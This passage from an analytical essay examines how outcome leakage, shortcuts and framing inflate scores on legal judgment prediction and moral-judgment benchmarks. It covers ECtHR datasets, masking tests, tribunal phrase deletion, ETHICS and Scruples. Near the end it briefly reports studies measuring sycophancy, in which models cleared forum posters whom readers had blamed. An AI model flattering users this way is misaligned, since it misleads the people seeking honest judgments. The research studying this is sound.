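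The 2019 Strasbourg dataset contains a much clearer leak. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues looked for differences between the two classes in its training set:

| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
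| Cases containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

Nearly three-quarters of the "no violation" cases were inadmissible, and their facts sections almost always opened with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, the procedure section gives this information, and the dataset leaves that section out. The procedure section also takes the first few paragraph numbers, so the facts of an admissible case start at a higher number.

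A program that labeled a case "no violation" if its text contained "represented", and "violation" otherwise, would get about three-quarters of these training cases right. The word predicts the result because it indicates the type of document, which depended on how the case ended, and not because having a lawyer affected the result.

The neural models relied on these clues. Adding "represented" to the facts of a violation case could flip a model's answer. Santosh and colleagues also trained a hierarchical BERT model on the original texts, and its macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2 when they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases. But when they removed the numbers from the training texts as well, the new model scored 82.7. Other clues, legitimate or not, were enough to replace the numbers, so a model that keeps its score after one giveaway is removed may be relying on another.

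This finding also makes it more plausible that document type explains part of the gap in the Groningen group's matched experiment. In that experiment, LEGAL-BERT's input was little more than the opening of the facts, where the stock sentence would appear. The datasets differ, so this remains an inference.

### Training a model to ignore the clues

Santosh and colleagues then tried to make a model ignore such clues. They trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. A co-author who was a legal expert on the Court sorted the resulting list into words that could play a part in legal reasoning and those that could not. For the violation task, the expert rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph".

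Next they used adversarial training, in which parts of a model work against each other. One part, F, turns the text x into a set of numbers. A classifier, C, uses those numbers to predict the outcome, y. Other parts, called discriminators, use the same numbers to guess the distracting features, such as the country, the length of the text or the presence of a rejected word. Each discriminator Dₖ tries to guess its feature zₖ correctly, while F and C adjust to minimise

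L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), zₖ)

where L measures error and λₖ sets how much weight each feature gets. The minus sign rewards F for making the discriminators fail, so F should learn to keep information about the outcome and lose information about the distractions.

To see whether this improved the model's reasoning, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced its answers with those an expert considered relevant. If the expert had marked five paragraphs, the researchers took the model's top five and counted the overlap. On the violation test cases, random choice scored 28.2 per cent, the original model 29.7, the model without paragraph numbers 31.5, and the fully adversarial model 34.5. The original model had a macro-F1 above 80, even though its top paragraphs matched the expert's barely more than random choice did. Adversarial training left macro-F1 almost unchanged,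 at 81.5.

The improvement is modest, and the test set had only 25 annotated cases. The expert who marked the paragraphs for this task had also chosen the forbidden words, so part of the gain may reflect one person's view of what matters. On LexGLUE's violation task, which used paragraph annotations from an earlier study, the score rose from 40.1 to 46.0, compared with 36.7 for random choice. That is better evidence, but more than half of the paragraphs the model relied on were still not among the expert's. Low overlap does not prove that a model relies on shortcuts, because the measure of influence is imperfect and two lawyers might also disagree about which paragraphs matter. Santosh and colleagues knew of no study of how far experts agree on this task.

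### Claims that failed

LexGLUE includes only admissible cases, which removes the stock sentence as a clue, but some answers are still easy to guess from the topic. In the training set, the Court found a violation in 85 per cent of cases alleging a breach of the right to a fair trial and 87 per cent of those about property, but 31 per cent of those about discrimination. A model that identifies a complaint about a slow trial can answer "fair trial violated" and usually be right without assessing whether the delay was justified.

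In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel tested how models handle failed claims. For each article of the Convention, they distinguished a positive outcome, where the Court found a violation, from a negative one, where the applicant claimed a violation and the Court did not find one. Standard datasets give a failed claim the same label as an article that nobody mentioned. A standard LEGAL-BERT model, trained separately for each kind of outcome, had an F1 of 74.9 on positive outcomes and 10.1 on negative ones, where random guessing scored 11.1.

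Valvoda and colleagues doubt that models do worse on negative outcomes because those outcomes are rare. Under Articles 8 and 13, their training data contained more negative outcomes than positive ones, and the models still did far worse on the negative ones. The researchers suggest that successful claims resemble earlier successes, whereas a claim usually fails because the judges see some difference between it and the precedents, so there may be no typical failed claim for a model to learn.

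They got better results by splitting the problem in two. One part of their model estimates the probability that the applicant claimed a violation, and the other the probability that such a claim would succeed:

P(claim fails) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation | claimed))

This raised the best F1 on negative outcomes to 24.0. The model relied on claims and successes both being fairly easy to predict, and Valvoda and colleagues acknowledge that it had not learned more law.

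The labels may also be partly to blame. The Groningen group found only 170 cases with no violation of Article 13, but Valvoda and colleagues have 1,197 negative outcomes for it in their training data alone. Valvoda and colleagues count every unsuccessful claim as negative, and Aletras and colleagues note that the Court often declines to decide a claim that overlaps with another. Many of the 1,197 are probably claims that the Court never ruled on. Reasoning about the right to an effective remedy would not predict those outcomes, because they depend on which questions the judges chose to answer.

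### What the judges' names measure

The Groningen group's surname experiment involves another kind of selection. The model's only input was a list showing which of 185 judges had sat in each case. Its accuracy averaged 65 per cent on balanced data, and for Article 13 it correctly classified 79 per cent of a separate set of violation cases. The group concluded that the judges in the chamber influence the decision to a large extent.

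The result does not support that conclusion. The judge elected for the State being sued always sits on the case, so the names help to identify the country, which in turn helps to predict the outcome. By the end of 2020, the Court had by its own count found at least one violation in 94 per cent of its judgments concerning Russia, but in only 40 per cent of those concerning Sweden. Judges also serve for limited periods, so their names give a rough date. The model might have scored 65 per cent even if the choice of judges had no effect on any decision.

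For example, in the group's data, chambers that included the Polish judge Lech Garlicki found no violation of Article 13 in 38 cases and a violation in 6. The data record only the chamber's decision, so Garlicki could have voted against the majority every time. A fairer test would compare panels that heard similar complaints against the same country in the same years. A simpler check would train a model on the country and year alone, then measure how much adding the judges' names improves its predictions.

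Judges' names are normally a shortcut rather than a leak, but they may be a leak when a three-judge committee decided the case, because committees take the repetitive cases. If a dataset includes both committee and chamber cases, a list of three names suggests that court staff or judges thought the answer was clear, and often that earlier applicants had won on the same point. A forecaster who knows the panel can fairly use that information, but it is a leak in a test of whether a model can work out the answer from the facts, because it reveals that someone at the court already expected a particular result.

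## Wording, headings and summaries that signal the outcome

Wording can reveal a result even when the choice of cases and facts does not. "The claimant told her manager about the bullying in May" and "the claimant alleged that she told her manager about the bullying in May" describe the same event, but the word "alleged" suggests the tribunal did not believe her. Some clues are plainer, such as a heading that names the answer, while others are so faint that they show up only when a program compares thousands of cases. Two studies from 2026 measured how much models depend on the plainer clues by deleting suspicious words and retesting the models.

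### Clues from plain to subtle

The most obvious clue is a label printed on the document. Polish courts head their judgments "WYROK", which means "judgment", so when a model has to classify a document as a judgment or an order, the heading contains the answer. Databases can also add labels. Ovcharov collected 1,000 Lithuanian decisions, and every one had a header from the court portal stating the type of case, which the models had to identify.

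Section and article numbers in a case description can also reveal the label. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* reports such numbers in some descriptions from two datasets for predicting which laws a case involves, one of them LexGLUE's Task B. The researchers replaced every number with a fixed character, because a program that looked only for legal references would miss some. This also erased dates and sums of money, which they thought rarely mattered for identifying a law. Replacing every number would work poorly in a test of whether the Court found a violation, since a fair-trial complaint like Association Ekin's can depend on how many years the proceedings took.

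Judges can also state the result in an ordinary sentence elsewhere in the text, in which case cutting off the ruling at the end does not help. Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions*, call such passages "spoilers". They collected 987 rulings from French courts of appeal on whether the children of separated parents should live with their mother, their father or each in turn. These rulings have no section titles, and judges scatter facts, reasons and decisions through them. Four people with legal training therefore divided up the rulings and labelled every segment as fact, earlier judgment, reason, decision or irrelevant.

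The courts chose the mother in 50 per cent of cases. The best classifier got 57 per cent right from the facts and reasons. JuriBERT, a French legal language model, got 96 per cent right from the decision segments and the earlier judgment, which it needed because an appeal court sometimes says only that it upholds that judgment. A researcher who had used whole rulings could easily have reported a score above 90 per cent for a system that was only finding the verdict.

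However, the remaining text still contained clues to the outcome, despite the classifiers' score of 57 per cent. Lawyers and laypeople who read the facts and reasons of 100 rulings guessed 89 to 96 per cent of the outcomes correctly. The reasons argue towards the decision, so a person can usually tell what it will be. The classifiers, which had about 670 rulings to learn from, could not. A current model probably could, and it would then score highly on these "spoiler-free" texts without forecasting anything.

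A procedural phrase is a clue to the outcome only if it appears more often with one result than with the other. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of American legal opinions that covers twelve areas of law. In its first version, between 17 and 22 per cent of the opinions in each group were written after the decision. Some concerned settlements, requests for a new trial or applications for lawyers' fees, and a party that applies for its fees has usually won. But one phrase about sending a case back for a new decision appeared in 96 per cent of both the won and the lost cases, so it did not help to identify the winner.

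Verbs of belief and doubt, such as "alleged", "failed to establish" and "did not accept", are harder to assess because their meaning depends on the stage of the case. Before a court has heard any evidence, everything in a complaint is an allegation, so the judge may write "alleged" throughout, whichever side wins.

Order and emphasis are the subtlest clues to the outcome. "Although the officer apologised, he had left the prisoner without water for nine hours" contains the same facts as "Although the officer had left the prisoner without water for nine hours, he apologised", but the first sounds like the start of a finding against the officer. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models slant factual text towards an institution's goal, offers a way to define this kind of slant by comparing each sentence with a neutral statement of the same fact. It counts a sentence as favouring the goal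 if the sentence amplifies good news, softens bad news, adds reassurance or hedges adverse evidence.

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much such framing reveals by predicting the winner from tone alone. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random won case above a random lost one, so guessing scores 0.5. On facts that judges wrote after a trial, tone scored 0.718 in one group of cases and 0.656 in another. On facts from the plaintiff's complaint, it scored 0.573 and 0.538 in the same groups.

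This difference fits the theory that judges slant the facts once they know the result, but it does not prove the theory, because a trial also gives a judge honest reasons for a harsher or warmer tone, such as having watched a witness lie. Across all stages, tone scored between 0.55 and 0.63, while models that used the words of the facts scored above 0.7, so most of the information those models used was something other than tone.

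### Summaries of finished judgments

A headnote is a summary that an editor or court officer places above a published judgment so that lawyers can see what it decided. Suppose a headnote reads "Pothole; broken street lamp; council aware of fault for a week; council liable". Deleting "council liable" removes the verdict, but the editor included the other items to explain that verdict, so they can still signal it.

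Language models now write similar summaries for datasets. To build *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, researchers used GPT-4-turbo to extract the facts, claims, outcome and reasons from about 19,000 British employment judgments. These judgments often open with a summary of the decision, so the result often came before the evidence in the model's input. The extracted statements of facts average about 80 words, so they omit nearly everything, and the model's input included the tribunal's reasons when it selected what to keep. This selection comes on top of the judge's own choice of what to include. The researchers also warn that judges' sentiment words may reveal the result.

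A builder can instruct the summariser to leave out the outcome and then check whether it did. Spangher and colleagues used a second language model to try to identify the winner from the extracted facts. They revised the extraction instructions until this checker reported no genuine leaks. A simple comparison of word frequencies then revealed leaks that the checker had missed, including settlement language and standard wording from the part of a complaint where the plaintiff requests relief.

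The checker probably missed these because it read one case at a time. A sentence in which a plaintiff asks for back pay and costs looks harmless, and only a count over many cases can show that it appears more often in one class than in the other. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) similarly argues that, in tests of reading, people who inspect single examples cannot find a pattern that exists only across the whole dataset.

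A summariser can create a leak that was not in the judgment. Some documents in the American collection were short forms on which the parties had agreed to send the case back. These forms contained no facts, so the extraction model invented some. In a hand check of 20 fact statements from that group, 5 were invented and followed a template, and 4 of those 5 had the same outcome label. The researchers removed 2,639 of the group's 52,841 cases, and 94 per cent of the removed cases had that label. The AUC of a word-frequency model fell from 0.740 to 0.719, while that of a fine-tuned language model fell only from 0.784 to 0.782. Checking the original forms for suspicious wording would not have found this fault, because the invented facts appeared only in the extraction model's output.

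### Searching for the answer without a model

A no-model baseline is the score of a trivial rule, such as always giving the most common answer or searching the text for the name of an answer. Ovcharov (LawRider Ltd) ran both rules on decisions from court registries in France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Registries publish each decision with details such as the type of court, the form of the document and sometimes the outcome, and benchmark builders use these details as ready-made answers.

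The search program looks for the names of the possible answers in the first 1,500 characters of the text that the models receive. It returns the longest name it finds, or the most common answer if it finds none.

In six tasks, the program was more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. For these tasks, Ovcharov added a masked control, which repeats the test with the suspected giveaway words removed. He replaced the names of the answers, in all their grammatical forms, with a placeholder and put the same questions to the same nine models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

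| Task | Commonest answer | Keyword search | Nine models | Nine models, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 50 | 96 | 99–100 | 52–100 |
| French court type | 33 | 84 | 99–100 | 92–100 |
| Polish judgment form | 33 | 66 | 67–74 | 57–71 |
| Czech judgment form | 50 | 56 | 58–96 | 45–91 |
| Lithuanian court type | 25 | 49 | 73–99 | 50–96 |
| French judgment form | 21 | 45 | 54–78 | 31–75 |

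The Dutch task asks whether a document is a court's ruling or an advisory opinion from the Procurator General. Before masking, every model was almost perfect. After masking, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8 to 52.3 per cent, little better than chance, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.1 points. Across all six tasks, 39 of the 54 model-task combinations showed a statistically significant drop. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within a point of its original score on five tasks and lost 4.2 points on the Czech one.

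The leak had therefore hidden large differences between models. On the Dutch task, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.6 points before masking and 47.6 points after. Sonnet 5 came first in five of the six masked tasks, although other models had led several of them while the names were visible.

A successful keyword search shows that the answer is in the text, but not that a model relies on it. On the French court-type task the search was right 84 per cent of the time, yet removing the names lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points. On the Polish task, masking reduced the search's score to 33 per cent, while the models still scored at least 57 per cent, even though they had barely beaten the search before masking. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same point about natural language inference. Even when one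 model can answer from only one of the two sentences, a model given both might ignore the other sentence but may well use it.

A failed search does not prove that a test is free of leakage either. On the Dutch court-type task, the search did no better than the 17 per cent achieved by always giving the most common answer, while Ovcharov's first seven models scored between 82 and 97 per cent. The text evidently contained other signs of which court had written it. Benchmark builders had also considered items hard if a model that saw only one of the two sentences got them wrong. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, a model that also saw a single word of the other sentence solved 15 per cent of those items.

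Masked scores can also mislead. Masking can lower a score by changing the format of a model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave multi-line answers to 89 of the Lithuanian questions before masking and 226 after, and Ovcharov scored only the first line, so part of the model's 18.7-point loss comes from formatting. Masking can also leave other clues in place. Every Dutch advisory opinion comes from the Procurator General's office, and the models that kept their scores after masking relied on that office's name, which remained in the document's metadata. A masked score is therefore an upper limit on how much legal understanding the task measures.

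Nearly all these labels describe the document rather than the verdict. A Polish court prints "WYROK" whoever wins, so the 96 and 84 per cent figures show how badly a registry benchmark can fail, but they do not measure leakage in outcome prediction. Only one of Ovcharov's tasks involved predicting outcomes. It gave models the facts section of French decisions, without the ruling, and seven possible outcomes to choose from. The keyword search found nothing useful and scored 32 per cent, the same as always choosing the most common outcome. The first seven models scored between 30 and 41 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 44.2 per cent.

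The task may have been too hard for a reason unrelated to leakage, so this score may not show how models perform once the leak is removed. The Court of Cassation, which reviews only how lower courts applied the law, issued 93 per cent of the decisions, and half of the facts sections had fewer than about 825 characters. A model given a few sentences about a dispute, and nothing about the legal grounds of the appeal, has little to reason from even if the text doesn't leak the outcome.

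### Deleting suspect phrases from tribunal cases

Watson and colleagues studied actual wins and losses in 13,253 British employment judgments. They extracted 33,158 separate claims, since one judgment may decide several, such as a claim of unfair dismissal and a claim about holiday pay. The possible answers were "win", "loss" and "other", which covered interim results such as an order for more evidence. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims. For the 1,128 test claims, a legal expert read the full judgments and recorded the outcomes.

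The input for each claim was a short label, such as "discrimination due to age", and the summary of the facts that GPT-4-turbo had written for the CLC-UKET dataset. Two doctoral students in employment law read the same input, predicted the outcomes and marked texts that revealed them. At least one of them marked 289 of the test claims, or 25.6 per cent. This count probably misses many subtle leaks, because their instructions were to choose "none" when the text did not explicitly state the outcome.

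The best macro-F1 was 0.623, compared with about 0.51 for the two students. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the claims marked as leaky than on the rest. The exception counted single words, so it could not recognise a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed". This supports the view that phrases revealed the results, although the leaky claims may also have been easier for other reasons.

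For a closer test, the researchers used a simple classifier based on three-word phrases. They gave another language model, DeepSeek, the classifier's 5,000 phrases without the weights or the outcomes, and asked it to list those that seemed to disclose a result. It listed 200, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then ran three experiments with this list. The scores below are macro-F1 on a scale of 100.

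| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
| Suspect phrases removed from the test texts | 60.85 |
| Suspect phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

Training on the suspect phrases alone tests whether they are sufficient for a good score, and they nearly are. A rule that always answered "loss" would score about 22.

Removing the phrases only from the test texts shows how much the classifier depends on them, because it learned to use them during training. Performance dropped by 1.42 points.

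Removing phrases that give away the outcome before training tests whether a classifier can predict it from the rest of the text. A classifier trained this way came within 0.65 points of the original score. Watson and colleagues conclude that models rely on giveaways when they are present but can still extract useful signal without them, so researchers should audit judgments rather than abandon them.

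Tests of reliance and recoverability can give very different results, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed with photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Blanking out a random 90 per cent of each test picture cut their image classifier's accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the first drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the damaged pictures rather than from lost information.

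Missing text is less likely to disrupt a phrase-counting classifier, but it could still account for some of the 1.42 points. Removing 200 equally common phrases at random would show how much. Watson and colleagues report neither this control nor confidence intervals. On a test of this size, 1.42 points is roughly 16 claims and 0.65 points is about 7.

### Whether useful signal survived

The recoverability result shows that the classifier did not need those 200 phrases. For the result to also show that useful legal signal survived, the list would have to contain nearly all the leaks, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

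Clues often duplicate one another. "The claimant failed to establish" contains the phrases "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish". If only "claimant failed to" is removed, a classifier can still use the other two. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) identifies such redundancy as a reason retrained models reach unexpectedly high accuracy. The Strasbourg model that Santosh and colleagues retrained without paragraph numbers recovered its score in the same way.

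The list is also uncertain. The law professor and the doctoral candidate who checked 30 of the phrases agreed on 73 per cent. The labels from DeepSeek, which compiled the list, matched the candidate's on 67 per cent and the professor's on 53 per cent, about the rate expected by chance if the professor had called half the phrases leaks. Only 10 of the 30 came from the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had labelled clean. Even if both reviewers had judged all 10 clean, such a small sample could not rule out leaks in a quarter of the rest, or about 1,200 phrases.

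The list probably also includes phrases that don't leak the outcome. "Unauthorised deduction from", which strongly predicted a win, is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. A claimant might well write it on the claim form, and such claims may succeed more often than others. "Sought to amend" can describe a request that the claimant made long before the decision.

The suspect phrases' score also suggests that they did more than reveal stated results. If a program got the leaky 25.6 per cent of claims right and guessed blindly on the rest, its expected macro-F1 would be at most about 54, assuming both groups had the same mix of outcomes. The suspect phrases reached 56, so they probably also helped with claims that the annotators had marked as clean. Some of that help may come from hints such as "claimant failed to", and some from harmless information about the type of claim.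 We therefore cannot use the sufficiency score to determine how much of the original 62 points came from leakage.

The comparison with experts is also inconclusive. Their guidelines allowed about a minute and a half per claim, while the classifiers were trained on 32,030 examples. Macro-F1 also gives the "other" class the same weight as wins and losses, although it makes up only 11.7 per cent of claims and lawyers may find such interim results hard to predict. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* reports an earlier exercise on whole cases, in which two experts had F1 scores of 0.71 for wins, 0.80 for losses and 0 for "other". If the students in the newer study had the same scores, their macro-F1 would be 0.50 even though they were good at telling wins from losses. On the earlier test, which weighted each class by its size, the experts scored 0.67 and the best model 0.56.

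Even a perfect list of phrases to delete would not change the choice of facts, which both the tribunal and GPT-4-turbo made knowing the outcome. If a summary mentions two missed disciplinary meetings because they decided the case, deleting "failed to" leaves the meetings in. The best-supported conclusion is that Watson and colleagues' classifier can do without 200 particular phrases. This is narrower than the conclusion they draw, and what the classifier uses instead is unknown.

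### Telling signal from unlisted clues

Testing whether the 200 phrases are the main leak requires no new data. If they are, a classifier that never learned them should do about equally well on the leaky and the clean claims, apart from any difference in difficulty. If it still does much better on the leaky ones, it is using other cues that reveal the outcome.

Researchers could also delete phrases in stages. After each round they would retrain the classifier, have reviewers who do not know the outcomes inspect the phrases it now relies on most, and remove any that the reviewers suspect of revealing the outcome. As a control, they would repeat the process with random deletions. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal because accuracy may not fall until every copy of a duplicated clue has been removed. In their artificial dataset, only 4 of 16 features were informative.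 When they removed the other 12 first, retraining each time, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative ones. With tribunal texts, though, many rounds of deletion would also remove legitimate evidence, so a late fall in the score could result from losing either that evidence or the last of the leaked clues.

Editing the source texts can test whether a model relies on their tone or on the facts. Suppose a summary says that the claimant "failed to attend two disciplinary meetings". Changing the words to "did not attend" keeps the facts the same, so the prediction should not change. Adding that the employer had never told the claimant about the meetings changes the facts in the claimant's favour, so the predicted chance of winning should rise. A model that responds to the first edit but not the second is relying on tone. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can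 ignore context, but they don't* edited one sentence of each pair in a similar way and found that models given both sentences mostly adjusted their answers correctly, even though their training data contained cues that gave away the answers. That result concerns short sentence pairs, so legal texts would need their own test.

Editing the summaries cannot show whether a fact was included only because it decided the case. Testing this requires documents written before the hearing, such as the claimant's form and the employer's response, which researchers can rarely get. A classifier trained on the masked summaries could then predict the outcomes of the same claims from those documents. If it still scored about 0.62, the signal would be real. A lower score would be ambiguous, because the documents also lack whatever came out at the hearing. Comparing claims the employer barely disputed with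 heavily contested ones would help explain the drop. Missing evidence should worsen predictions mainly in contested claims, whereas losing hidden clues to the outcome should worsen them in both groups.

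## Moral benchmarks built from stories and online disputes

Tests of moral judgment take many of their questions from short scenarios that paid writers invent, and from posts in which someone describes a quarrel and asks strangers who was wrong. A writer who invents a scenario to illustrate a wrong act already knows the answer, so wording that reveals it is outcome leakage in the strict sense. A person who posts about a quarrel does not know how the strangers will vote, but tells the story from one side. This framing can sway the voters as well as the model.

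### Invented scenarios

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For about 10,000 short commonsense items, crowdworkers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed.

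This filter removes ambiguous cases, as intended, but it may also favour leaky ones. Readers will agree more easily about a scenario in which a man "sneaks out" with some money than about one in which he leaves with it and they have to work out whether it was his.

Hendrycks and colleagues took precautions against such cues. For several tasks, workers wrote scenarios in pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, a woman who gets too much change from a clerk either "knowingly left" or "instantly returned it". The researchers also built a "Hard Test" set by repeatedly training two small language models on part of the data and keeping the examples those models did worst on.

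The nearest equivalent to a keyword baseline averages numerical representations of the words in a scenario and ignores their order. On the ordinary commonsense test, it was right 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 90.4 per cent for the best model, RoBERTa-large. The duties test gives credit only when a model gets every example in a related group right. Word averaging scored 18.2 per cent on this test, compared with 6.3 per cent for guessing. That guessing rate implies groups of four, so if the errors were independent, word averaging got about 65 per cent of single examples right (0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18). On the virtues test, it did no better than guessing.

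Individual words therefore account for roughly 13 to 15 points in parts of ETHICS, but not all of that is leakage. In "I kicked my dog", the word "kicked" describes the wrong act, so a model's judgment should depend on it.

On the Hard Test version of the commonsense task, word averaging fell to 44.0 per cent, below the score of close to 50 expected if words carried no clues. The filter probably kept examples in which the usual clues point to the wrong answer, along with some that have doubtful labels. This makes the test harder, but the wording still carries information about the answers.

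Hiding part of the question would be a more direct check. In one task, a model reads a role, such as high school teacher, and decides whether a supposed duty follows from it. "I should let students cheat on their tests" is unreasonable whatever the role, while "I should cook dinner for my students" might be reasonable for someone who runs a boarding house. Hendrycks and colleagues report no score for a model that sees only the duty. No one appears to have masked suspect words and repeated the test, as Ovcharov did with court documents.

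Any cues in ETHICS also passed into later work. Delphi, a model that answers moral questions, was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes as 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations. The bank combines the commonsense part of ETHICS with three other datasets and keeps the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged. There appears to be no keyword baseline for the whole bank. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, argues that a model trained this way can at best mimic the people who supplied the judgments. If some of those people wrote scenarios to fit an answer, the model may also learn their writing habits.

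*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) checked how closely a model's verdicts followed the literal text. Across 148 scenarios, the correlation between the similarity of two texts and the similarity of the model's predictions was only 0.19. For some topics it was above 0.8 or below −0.8, but those figures come from a handful of pairs. The low overall correlation is evidence against crude text matching, but it does not rule out a reaction to single loaded words, because two texts can share one such word and otherwise be quite different.

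### Disputes told by one party

About 11,000 longer items in ETHICS come from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on Reddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement, then balanced the two verdicts. *Scruples* (2020) includes 32,766 anecdotes from the same forum with about 627,000 judgments. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi kept the divisive cases and had models predict how the votes split.

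A poster can introduce hindsight into these texts by returning after the vote to add a note such as "Edit: you're right, I've apologised". To guard against this, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded edited posts from their test sets. Lourie and colleagues recovered each post's original text from a copy that a program leaves in the comments, and dropped the post if they could not find one.

An unedited post was written before the vote, so nothing in it can come from the vote. Nearly all posters hope that readers will clear them, so that hope is weak evidence of how a particular vote went.

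Unlike a court, forum voters hear only one side of a dispute, so their vote is a judgment of the poster's account. If a poster leaves out that a neighbour had already warned them twice about noise, voters may side with the poster, and a model that does the same is scored as correct. Researchers usually treat high agreement among voters as a sign that a label is reliable, but voters who read a one-sided story may also agree because the narrator was persuasive.

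Lourie and colleagues looked for giveaways with several simple baselines. A classifier that used only style, such as punctuation, had a macro-F1 of 0.162 on the anecdotes, almost the same as the 0.161 for a baseline that used no text. The best word-counting method reached 0.229, the language model RoBERTa 0.305, and people 0.490. These results are mildly reassuring about obvious cues, but the baselines may have missed subtler ones, since the language models of 2020 also did poorly on these stories.

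The second part of Scruples gave clearer results. Lourie and colleagues extracted short phrases from the posts' titles, such as "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs", paired them at random, and had crowdworkers choose the less ethical action in each pair. Guessing scored 0.505, a word-counting classifier 0.643 and people 0.804, so the classifier closed nearly half the gap between guessing and human performance using words alone. In the training data, actions with the verb "ruining" were judged less ethical 92 times and more ethical 18 times, while those with "ordering" were judged less ethical 3 times and more ethical 31 times.

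The word "ruining" in the title "Ruining my sister's wedding" is already a judgment of what happened. This is not leakage, because the poster chose the word without knowing how the crowdworkers would answer. But the crowdworkers had only the title to judge from, so a different title for the same event could have changed their answer.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have used the same forum to test for flattery. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built the ELEPHANT benchmark partly from 4,000 of the forum's posts, taking the top comment on each as the right answer. Eight models cleared the poster in 42 per cent of the cases where the top comment had blamed the poster, and Cheng and colleagues count this as sycophancy.

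Some apparent errors in models' verdicts may be honest disagreement. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had 200 people judge posts for which both the top comment and a response from a person or a model had found the poster in the wrong. The participants thought the poster was not in the wrong in 27 per cent of judgments. A top comment is one reader's reaction to one party's account, so it is a weak standard for calling a model's verdict an error.

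*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning on 1,000 scenarios against more than 23,000 human-written criteria, rather than against a single verdict. The scenarios come from two earlier dilemma datasets and from experts who worked from case studies and debates. Leakage could still occur if a scenario states the considerations that earn credit. For example, if a case says that a nurse had promised to tell a patient's wife the truth, and one criterion is whether the model mentions the promise, a model could meet it by paraphrasing the case.

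*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that when frontier models write such criteria themselves, they cover 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human versions. The paper interprets this as evidence of moral understanding. That is plausible, but the result would look similar if the case texts made it obvious which considerations mattered. The natural baseline would be a program that restates every sentence of the case, but there appears to be no score for one.

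Each scenario in *Harsher on Male?* (2026) contains a dialogue between parties already labelled "AGGRESSOR" and "VICTIM", and one of the study's prompts has a language model turn the dialogue into a first-person story told by the aggressor. If these stories were used to test whether a model can identify who was at fault, it could get every one right by always blaming the narrator. This leak should have much less effect on the study's own question, whether models judge men more harshly than women, because the male and female versions of each story share it.

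### One dispute in three tellings

An anecdote in Scruples can be retold to imply different judgments without changing the events. An insurance seller in uniform knocked at the poster's door. The poster said "Sorry, not interested" before the seller could speak, and closed the door. Below are a condensed version of the poster's account and two invented retellings, with the words that convey judgment in italics.

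> The poster: A salesperson knocked, *obviously* there to sell me something. I already have insurance I'm happy with. I said "Sorry, not interested", closed the door and *saved us both time*.

> The salesperson: I knocked at a house on my round. The person who opened *cut me off* before I could give my name and *shut the door in my face*.

> A third party: An insurance seller knocked at A's door. A, who already had insurance, said "Sorry, not interested" before the seller had spoken, and closed the door.

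All seven voters in the dataset blamed the salesperson. Nobody knows how they would have voted on the second version, but its harshest phrase is close to the poster's own title, "Closing the door in a salespersons face?", and the poster reported that a friend had found this rude. Posters who tell only their own side do not always flatter themselves, and some post because they suspect they were wrong.

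The third version has no loaded words, but it still reflects choices about what to include. A's insurance, which the seller could not have known about, counts in A's favour, while the fact that the seller had not yet spoken counts against A. Without these two details, the story is only that someone declined an offer and closed a door, which leaves hardly anything to judge. *BayesBench* (2026) sorts the sentences of such stories by their role in the verdict and has a separate category for what the other party did, since this can move blame towards or away from the poster. If the poster left out some of the other party's conduct, neutral wording cannot restore it.

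### What happens when researchers retell a dispute

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from early 2025. A language model rewrote each post in several ways, and four other models from 2024 and 2025 chose among five verdicts, including "no one at fault" and "all at fault". Two people checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

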